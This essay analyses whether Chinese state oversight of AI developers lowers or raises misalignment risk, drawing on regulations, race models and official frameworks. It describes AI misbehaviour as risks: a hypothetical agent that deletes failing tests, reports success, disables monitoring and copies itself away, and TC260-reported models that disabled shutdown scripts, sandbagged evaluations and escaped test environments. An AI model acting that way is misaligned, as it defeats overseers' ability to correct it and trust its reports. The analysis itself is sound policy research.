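# Does party-state oversight of Chinese AI developers lower or raise misalignment risk?

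## How China oversees its AI developers

Most of the companies that build large AI models in China are private, and they compete hard with one another. The party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs, licenses their products, invests in some of the companies, sets national targets for the industry and can punish a firm that disobeys. Some observers expect a strong state to keep companies from racing, that is, from cutting safety work or rushing a release because a rival might get ahead. Others expect national targets, censorship and official secrecy to make dangerous AI failures more likely.

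An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a company might ask an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer as well as write text, to repair a program so that it passes all its tests. The agent instead deletes the tests that fail and reports success. The damage stays small as long as an engineer can notice this, restore the tests, and retrain the agent or switch it off. Loss of control begins when humans can no longer reliably correct, restrict or shut down the system, for instance because the agent has also disabled the monitoring software and copied itself to a machine that the company does not know about.

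Misuse is a different problem. If a criminal tells the same agent to break into a hospital's network and it obeys, the agent has done what its user intended, and the harm comes from the person. A chatbot that tells a Chinese user about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 raises another separate problem. Its answer violates content control, the rules and tests that keep a model's output within what the state permits. One could call the answer misaligned in a narrow sense, since the developer trained the model to avoid the subject, but it doesn't make the model harder for anyone to correct or turn off. A regulator could become very good at preventing such answers without knowing which agents delete their tests.

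### One word for safety and security

Chinese officials use one word, *anquan* (安全), for protection against all of these. It covers both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm), according to a translator's note in *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An English headline about Chinese "AI safety" may therefore concern hacking, political speech or something else. For example, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 on a state-led project to test large models. The worries behind the project included data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

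In official use, "safety" has leaned towards public order. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects impressions from that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Alvin Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described the working definition of safety as security and control of information. He found that loss of control over AI was largely absent from companies' priorities and that they treated safety as a matter of compliance. Paul Triolo was more hopeful. He saw a growing community of Chinese safety researchers and thought the official meaning was starting to widen. Both men are reporting conversations at one event, and their impressions are compatible if the meaning has so far widened mainly in research institutes.

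### The companies and their owners

Most of what follows concerns eight developers. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are large, publicly traded internet groups. ByteDance, which owns Douyin and TikTok, is still privately owned. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and surprised observers worldwide in January 2025 with a capable reasoning model. The state now owns part of it. Moonshot, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax began as venture-funded start-ups, and Zhipu and MiniMax have since listed in Hong Kong.

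According to Graylin and colleagues, China's central and local governments are seeking equity in AI start-ups, but founders who plan to expand abroad often resist because a state shareholder can become a liability in foreign markets.

Several of these companies publish open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen series, DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Anyone can download the weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model responds, and run or modify the model on their own machines, even if the developer doesn't release the training data. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the Chinese government can stop such releases, and infers that officials did not consider the latest ones an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the officials examined those models for misalignment or had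 other risks in mind.

### Investor, regulator and buyer

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) use company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents to sort the Chinese state's dealings with private AI firms into three roles. They argue that it is too simple to describe the state as giving orders and the firms as carrying them out, as foreign accounts often do.

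As an investor, the state typically holds a minority stake. It influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares with special rights, while private managers, often the founders, run the company day to day. As a regulator, the central government sets goals and gives local governments some discretion in how to meet them. City and provincial officials rely more on subsidies, tax breaks, grants and selective oversight than on rigid enforcement, and firms help shape the rules.

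The state's third role is as a buyer. Cheng and Lim find that contracts and regulations restrict what suppliers may do with government data, so firms often turn to public, synthetic or proprietary data. This challenges a common theory that autocracy helps AI innovation because ministries and police forces give their suppliers vast amounts of data. The central government also does not openly steer orders to a favoured supplier. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China and the planning agency wrote for government offices that want to use such models, recommend no particular model or provider.

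If officials usually oversee developers through money, it matters what they pay for. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on job creation, business and tax-base growth, innovation output and social stability. A mayor who awards subsidies with those measures in mind has little reason to reward a company for checking whether its model deceives people.

The evidence that the state steers developers through incentives has limits. Cheng and Lim do not try to quantify the state's influence, and they acknowledge that public documents may not reveal every channel of it. Their named case studies are Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, JD.com, Yitu, Huawei, iFlytek and Ping An, which include three of the eight developers above but none of the newer ones, which now produce some of China's strongest models. The state can also still give direct orders. After a foreign investment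 review, China blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a Singapore-based maker of AI agents, according to Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026). The state also issues licences, so a small shareholding is a poor measure of its power over a firm.

### Who does what

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing for American negotiators, describes Chinese AI governance as deliberately fragmented, with agencies that have overlapping agendas and check one another. It says Xi Jinping has balanced senior leaders' portfolios instead of placing AI under one chain of command. The bodies below matter most for developers.

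| Body | What it is | Its part in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Internet regulator, answering to a party commission | Clears generative AI services for the public; regulates online content, algorithms and data |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Planning agency | Investment, computing infrastructure, coordination across ministries |
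| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards committee | Drafts AI safety standards and the national AI Safety Governance Framework |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under MIIT | Tests AI products against its own safety benchmark |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-supported research laboratory | Builds models and the tools to evaluate them |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of existing institutions | Speaks for China in international AI safety talks |

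The CAC has the most direct power over developers, and its background in propaganda explains much about how it uses that power. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. The ministry and the planning agency, the NDRC, exist to make industry grow. Asia Society notes that the NDRC has gained influence over AI policy but concentrates on data centres and the supply chain, and pays little attention to the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The police and state security ministries add expertise in hacking and intelligence.

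Lower-level bodies have the technical knowledge of how models fail. On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the research organisation Concordia AI. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT and the national cyber emergency team, as well as a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for evaluating information security. At the first meeting Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they materialise. TC260's published priorities for 2026 include agent safety and a scheme for grading AI applications by risk.

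In February 2026 CAICT also issued a new version of its safety benchmark, a standard set of tests, which adds deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. According to AI Safety in China, the tests planned for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new version, and CAICT has usually published results without naming the products. Companies can also choose not to take part, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to register.

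The Shanghai AI Laboratory is perhaps China's most capable evaluator. It trains the InternLM family of large models, which gives its staff inside knowledge of such systems that outside testers rarely have. It also runs OpenCompass, an evaluation platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks. But the laboratory has a conflict of interest, as Triolo explains in the account by Graylin and colleagues, because it develops frontier models, takes government support, operates commercially and may have to judge its competitors.

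CnAISDA is a loose coalition, not a regulator, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and its main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. Its founders presented it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It does not test models, although several members do. Its exact relationship to the government is unclear. Singer and colleagues expect it to have an effect mainly by giving standing to people such as Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Both belong to a circle of scholars and former officials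 who brought the debate about catastrophic AI risk into Chinese policy.

### The rules, from 2022 to 2026

Chinese regulators have written rules for one kind of product after another. Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees, took effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC issued them with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. These rules introduced the practice of registering algorithms with the CAC.

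The CAC then turned to generative AI, releasing draft rules in April 2023. In July, it and six other agencies published the final version, the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August. The Measures commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", a formula that Webster traces to Xi's speeches of 2014. Their main practical requirement is that companies register a generative AI service and complete a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. A February 2024 document sets out how developers should filter their training data and test a model's answers before launch, mainly to keep out content that the state forbids.

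The duty applies only when a company offers a model to the public. A model used only in-house, to write the company's own code or run its own experiments, is exempt. That makes sense for censorship, since the public doesn't read the output, but it leaves a large gap for misalignment, because a new and powerful agent is likely to work first on its developer's own computers.

Labelling rules followed in March 2025, according to zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index of official documents. They require companies to mark AI-generated content, which helps people recognise fakes but does not affect whether a model does what its developers intended. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that autumn added a clause on AI, but AI Safety in China noted that it created no new legal requirements. Rules on AI companions came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect in July. They include a ban on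 AI partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The text that comes closest to addressing misalignment is the set of guidelines on AI agents that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued on 8 May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), they define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* says that developers should distinguish between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that the agent may take with permission, and decisions that the agent may take alone. The user keeps the final say over all of them. A CAC official listed "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks of agents, along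 with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions, in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026).

The guidelines' strictness depends on where an agent is used. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to allow and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely on self-assessment, reporting and industry self-discipline. An agent that repairs code in an ordinary company, like the one that deleted its tests, would probably fall under the lighter rules, however capable its model is. Much of the text consists of requests that officials study or explore measures, so its force will depend on later standards and regulations.

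In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Days later, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The controls would cover transfers of the technology itself, not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app. China has no general AI law. Two groups of legal scholars have proposed one, and both now stress extreme risks, but according to AI Safety in China, it was unclear in spring 2026 whether or when the state would adopt such a law.

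### The missing inspector

No Chinese body is publicly known to have statutory power to demand a developer's unreleased model and test it for frontier risks such as deception or resistance to shutdown. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most likely candidate, but Triolo finds little public evidence that it can require access before deployment or that its findings are automatically tied to a regulator's approval. Asia Society concludes more broadly that Beijing lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risk. It calls this an expertise-authority gap, meaning that no single body has both the knowledge to evaluate the models and the power to give developers orders. It finds the same gap in Washington, where the government's main testing centre relies on voluntary agreements with companies.

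The gap may not be a legal one. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Chinese regulators already have the authority and operational capacity to enforce rules on catastrophic risk, since they make companies follow content rules far more onerous than any Western rule on such risks. The argument is persuasive about authority, because a regulator that can hold back a chatbot over its political answers could presumably also require other test results. It is weaker about capacity, because checking answers against a list of forbidden subjects takes different skills from finding out whether an agent behaves well only when watched. The people who can do the second task work mostly in laboratories and institutes outside the CAC.

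### Compared with what, and for which risk

Whether party-state oversight lowers or raises risk depends on what it is compared with. The causal question is whether the same Chinese companies, with the same rivals and the same shortage of chips, would build better- or worse-behaved systems if the state did not license them, fund them, set them targets and police what their models say. Nobody can observe that case, so the evidence has to be indirect. One could instead compare China with the United States, where companies answer to a different mix of courts, investors and agencies, but the two countries also differ in chips, capital and talent, so a gap in safety between them could have other causes. Comparing the present system with an improved one, in which the CAC asked for evidence about loss of control as part of filing, would help reformers but show little about the effect of the system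 that exists.

The risk in question is misalignment, especially the kind that could lead to loss of control. Rules that prevent fraud or stop chatbots from discussing Tiananmen affect this risk only if they also change how fast developers move, how much effort they put into safety, whether anyone detects a failure, or whether anyone can still correct it.

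## What theory predicts about state control and AI risk

Oversight can change misalignment risk through four channels. Pace is how fast developers build and release more capable models. Safety effort is the time, staff and computing power they spend on making those models behave as intended. Detection is whether someone notices a failure and tells the people who could act on it. Correction is whether those people can still retrain the system, restrict it or switch it off.

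The same policy can lower risk in one way and raise it in another. If the state starts jailing executives whose agents cause serious accidents, companies will probably test more carefully. But an engineer who discovers that an agent has disabled its monitoring software will then have a strong reason to keep quiet, which makes such problems harder to detect.

More safety work can also lead laboratories to develop AI faster, which offsets some of the benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulated three competing laboratories that each put half their computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety. The chance of catastrophe was 75% in this scenario, which Gan presents as an illustration, not a forecast. When Gan raised the safety share to 25% at every laboratory, the risk fell only to 54%, because the safety work made speed less dangerous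 and the laboratories responded by putting more computing power into capability as well.

### Stopping companies from racing

The argument that a strong state lowers risk starts from competition. A company that spends three extra months on testing pays for the whole delay, but if the testing prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, treats this as a market failure that governments would have to fix mainly through direct regulation.

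*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

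A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The expected harm is *ε*/*n*, because the team wins one time in *n* and its shortcuts do harm only if it wins. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected harm, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, they choose complete safety.

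With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance. With more rivals, each team is less likely to be the one whose shortcuts matter, but a shortcut still gives it the same advantage. Enmity lowers safety because it makes losing worse. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution. Extra teams can make the race safer, however, when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than shortcuts, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to cut corners.

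Under this model, a government could lower the risk by merging teams, which Armstrong and colleagues consider the most helpful way to reduce their number, or by forbidding a low *s*. In Gan's simulation, a rule that binds all three laboratories lengthens the most dangerous stage of development from 18 months to 69 and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. That stage runs from AI that can automate the engineering of new models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. A party-state that can make eight competing developers obey the same rule therefore has a power to enforce that a voluntary pledge lacks. The price war among Chinese developers offers some evidence about whether Beijing uses that power.

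In the model, safety only slows developers down, which is too simple. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that a product needs some safety to work, and suggested adding a regulator to the model. For example, customers will notice an agent that deletes files. The objection is weaker for an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to escape supervision, because customers can't respond to a fault that hasn't appeared yet.

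Companies may also slow down without state control. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, and equally capable firms can keep to the pace of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

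These two models have opposite implications for secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress for a while has more reason to stop cooperating, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when two teams know each other's capability, because the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. But Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to a rival. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond to each other better fits companies that release new models every few months, and their model counts against a system in which laboratories and officials keep their progress secret.

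### A rival abroad

Beijing can punish Alibaba or DeepSeek but not OpenAI, and the race model shows why this matters. For three companies with an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* held at 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.67 and a 33% chance of disaster. If governments merge them into two national projects, each of which regards the other's victory as a disaster, there are fewer teams but enmity doubles, so safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%. A state that ends a commercial race at home can therefore make the outcome worse if it uses the companies to compete in a more hostile race abroad.

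Opponents of the optimistic view think that states put competition with rivals ahead of safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they could not bear to fall behind a rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies cite a race between nations to resist regulation at home, especially in the United States but also in China.

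Restraint at home can raise global risk if a rival keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading country that restrains its laboratories while a country six months behind does not. A ceiling on monthly risk cuts the leader's own chance of catastrophe, ignoring the follower, from 75% to 65%. With the follower included, the global chance rises from 80% to 97%, because the ceiling slows the leader late, when models are already dangerous, and the follower catches up with a weaker safety programme. A 12-month pause that the leader spends on safety research lowers the global risk to 29%, assuming that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes. If the follower carries on to the end, the risk is 94% with the pause and 99% without it.

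Chinese developers, however, are mostly followers. In an interview in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says they see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. In Gan's model, if the follower's research slows by a quarter, the leader can pause for 13.5 months instead of 12 without losing its lead, and the global risk falls from 29% to 24%. Gan had chip restrictions in mind, but a slowdown imposed by Beijing would enter the model in the same way. The risk falls only if American developers use the extra six weeks to slow down.

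The country that is behind may have the stronger urge to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, with a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing. If both fear losing control enough, each has a selfish reason to pause. At lower levels of fear, in a case the paper calls Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They were individuals playing a game, so this is modest evidence about governments.

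The best reply is that winning the AI race may bring less advantage than the competitors think. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real: each country is tempted to race even though both would do better with joint restraint. However, he doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. But the leaders in Beijing and Washington would have to share Sheehan's doubts for this to make a pause more likely to last.

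### The party's interest in staying in power

Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that Beijing is obsessed with control and has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten the Communist Party's grip on power. According to Newsio (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark likewise thinks China has little incentive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match human experts across most fields. He recalled Elon Musk's account of telling Chinese officials at a meeting in early 2023 that a superintelligence, not the party, would end up controlling the country.

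This argument assumes that the party puts its survival above its other goals, that its leaders believe uncontrollable AI is a real possibility, and that they fear it more than they fear falling behind. Few people would dispute that the party wants to survive, but the other two assumptions are much less certain.

Sheehan told Thompson that many Americans in the field have long interpreted each new result as a sign of approaching AGI, and that China's political leadership has not. Sheehan said Xi sees AI mainly as something that helps many industries. A leader who sees AI that way has no particular reason to worry that it will replace him.

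Fear of falling behind also pushes the party to pursue AI despite the risks. In 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute writes that the party leadership responded by seeing AI as something to seize rather than fear. An older South China Morning Post column, *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, argues that with other countries in the race, Beijing must compete to win even if it might unleash a power it cannot control. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* finds in today's leadership both the party's instinct to overregulate and Xi's impatience for faster innovation.

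The strongest objection is that the party may fear something other than misalignment. Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing worries chatbots' answers could lead people to question the party. A government with that fear will invest in filtering answers rather than in catching misaligned behavior, such as agents deleting their tests.

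Any government would lose power to an uncontrollable machine, so fear of losing power doesn't by itself explain why the party would be more careful than an elected government. One possible reason is that a party that expects to rule for decades has to live with the results of a gamble, whereas a president may have left office by then. This reasoning is more plausible for the party's top leaders than for a provincial official who hopes for promotion in three years.

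### Halting a system quickly

Once something has gone wrong, a state with concentrated power has an advantage because it can order a company, cloud providers and data centres to withdraw a service without waiting for a court or a vote in parliament.

An order to stop is useful only if someone knows what to stop and can still reach it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI unless they prepare. Preparing would include tracking AI hardware, investing in ways to monitor chips and finding out what developers' models can do. Filing doesn't give officials this information about a model that a company uses only in-house. Officials also can't withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

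The same weakness came up in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong debate about whether the world should prefer American AGI to Chinese. One commenter thought that Chinese censorship and state control of the media would make the world less likely to hear of warning shots, the smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, and cited the suppression of information about the origins of Covid. Another replied that top labs publish little in either country, so both are equally opaque.

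Both may be right about the public, but an emergency order depends on what the officials who can give it know. State inspectors could in principle see things that newspapers cannot. But if engineers and local officials expect punishment for bad news, as models of concealment in hierarchies suggest, Beijing may learn of a failure no sooner than anyone else. It would then have strong powers to correct failures but be poor at detecting them, and a fast order would not make up for the weeks lost before it.

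### Rewarding what officials can measure

Even if the party feared misalignment, it would have to act through companies and officials, whom it can reward only for what it can observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how such rewards can backfire, starting with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

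In the relevant version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer wants a worker to do two jobs but can measure only one of them. The worker will put in a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how to divide them between the jobs. The result is worth nothing without the unmeasured job. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that even the smallest bonus for the measured job draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even though the employer could measure part of the work.

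Suppose a Chinese laboratory has 100 hours a week to divide between content work, which a regulator tests, and alignment work, which nobody tests. Let the value of the result be the content hours multiplied by the alignment hours, so that it is zero if the laboratory spends no time on one of them. With a fixed payment, the laboratory has no reason to refuse an instruction to split its time equally, and the value is 50 × 50 = 2,500. Now the regulator adds a bonus of one point for every hour of content work that shows up in the tests. The laboratory would earn 50 points from an equal split but 100 from spending all its time on content, so it drops alignment and the value falls to 100 × 0 = 0.

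| Arrangement | Content hours | Alignment hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment, equal split | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Bonus for content | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus, with 20 hours of overtime | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass mark that takes 60 hours, the rest on alignment | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Pass mark that takes 90 hours, the rest on alignment | 90 | 10 | 900 |

The overtime case is the most worrying for a regulator because the policy looks very successful to anyone who sees only the content score. The bonus makes staff work harder, and the score more than doubles.

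Filing works more like a pass mark than a bonus, which weakens the prediction considerably. If a company has 100 hours and its chatbot needs 60 hours of content work to pass, further content work earns it nothing. It could spend the other 40 hours on alignment, which is almost as good as an equal split. The danger grows as the pass mark rises, because fewer hours are left. The company also may not spend the spare hours on alignment, since customers pay for more capable models. American laboratories face the same temptation, so it isn't specific to state control.

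Content control and alignment work might also support each other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for the measured job becomes more attractive if doing that job makes the other one easier. Engineers who build tools to catch forbidden answers could perhaps use them to catch deceptive ones. If the jobs compete instead, the model implies that different people should do them. One team would work towards the content target, and another, on a fixed salary, would do the alignment work that is hard to score.

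### Regulators that also promote growth

Officials divide their attention in the same way. A mayor judged on growth hurts their own chances of promotion by delaying a local company's model for more tests, and can't easily claim credit if those tests prevent a disaster.

An independent regulator could insist on the tests anyway, but China's regulators belong to the same system that sets the growth targets. The planning agency, for example, helped write the guidelines on AI agents. One of the LessWrong commenters argued that the United States has more checks and balances, such as courts, a free press and voters, and that these might push a government AI project towards responsible decisions. In China, an official who thinks a national project is moving too fast has few people outside the hierarchy to turn to.

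Inspectors can still be competent without being independent. China supervises its civil nuclear plants through bodies inside party-led ministries, alongside inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a regulator can be strict when the leadership wants it to be, and the party's backing may give it more power over a rich company than an independent agency would have. It is much weaker when the leadership wants a model released by a certain date, because the pressure then comes from the people who could otherwise protect it.

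## What official documents say about loss of control

The party's interest in its own survival gives it a reason to restrain AI developers only if its leaders believe AI could escape human control. Since September 2024, Chinese officials and party writers have raised that possibility in at least six published texts. Most are not binding, and the later ones share whole phrases, so the texts are better evidence of what officials worry about than of what officials will require companies to do.

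### The frameworks of 2024 and 2025

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, released its first AI safety framework on 9 September 2024. The committee's stated aims in the English text, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), are to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. China first included an explicit scenario of future loss of control in this framework, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The committee wrote that it could not rule out that an AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

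TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released Version 2.0 in September 2025. In its new scenario, an AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. Unlike gradual progress, such a leap may not give officials time to notice a problem and write a rule. Version 2.0 also adds a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website, this principle concerns risks to human survival.

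*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework's remedies. The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control". Such a switch would work on a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it would do much less against the AI in the framework's scenario, which has already copied itself.

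Sheehan and Singer think Beijing wrote both versions mainly for domestic readers, although each came with an official English translation. The regulator launched version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, even though the United Nations General Assembly met the following week, and standards bodies had already begun turning version 1.0 into domestic standards. The acknowledgements name leading universities and laboratories as well as Alibaba and Huawei, so the text is fair evidence of what China's AI policy experts think. It is weaker evidence of what the leadership thinks, because it lists nearly thirty risks without indicating which the party would deal with first.

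### Xi's speech and the third framework

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents apply to products already on sale. They call for developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, The Straits Times reported. The guidelines list loss of control as a risk alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. The term therefore probably refers mostly to ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and only incidentally to an AI that seeks power, though the measures would help with both.

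Until then the top leadership had said little on the subject. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency protocols that would include suspending risky experiments. The official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and AI Safety in China concluded that experts rather than leaders were driving the discussion of frontier risks.

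That changed in July 2026, when Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for what Concordia AI says was the first time. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch both the risks in the technology itself and those from its use. He made the same point at the White House on 24 September (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026) and again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

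TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in Chinese and English on 14 September, between the Shanghai speech and the White House visit. The committee warns in the preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise by themselves and recursively improve. It asks whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

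The section on model safety is the largest advance on the earlier versions. Under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations, TC260 describes a model that breaks rules to finish a task. The model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. This is misalignment in the same sense as when an agent deletes failing tests and reports success.

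The committee then gives examples from industry reports. Some models told to shut down rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being evaluated, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models have also broken out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes systems harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust. By 2026 it was describing the behaviour of existing models rather than the possible future behaviour it had written about in 2024.

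The same chapter's "inherent" risks of AI also include hallucinations, leaks of personal data, and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. The opening principles make promoting innovation the first priority and preventing risk the starting point and aim of governance, so an official could quote the document to justify either caution or speed.

Parts of the document also come straight from Xi. The first sentence of the preface is from the Shanghai speech, and the principle on loss of control ends with the requirement that AI always remain under human control. A committee can evidently adopt a leader's phrase in a technical document within two months. The six texts are therefore not six independent judgements, since a committee writing about AI safety after July 2026 can hardly leave out Xi's phrase. The passage on shutdown scripts is better evidence that officials understand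 the problem, because the committee could have repeated Xi's phrase without adding that passage.

### The Qiushi essay

The strongest warning appeared in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website (求是网, 2026) repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*.

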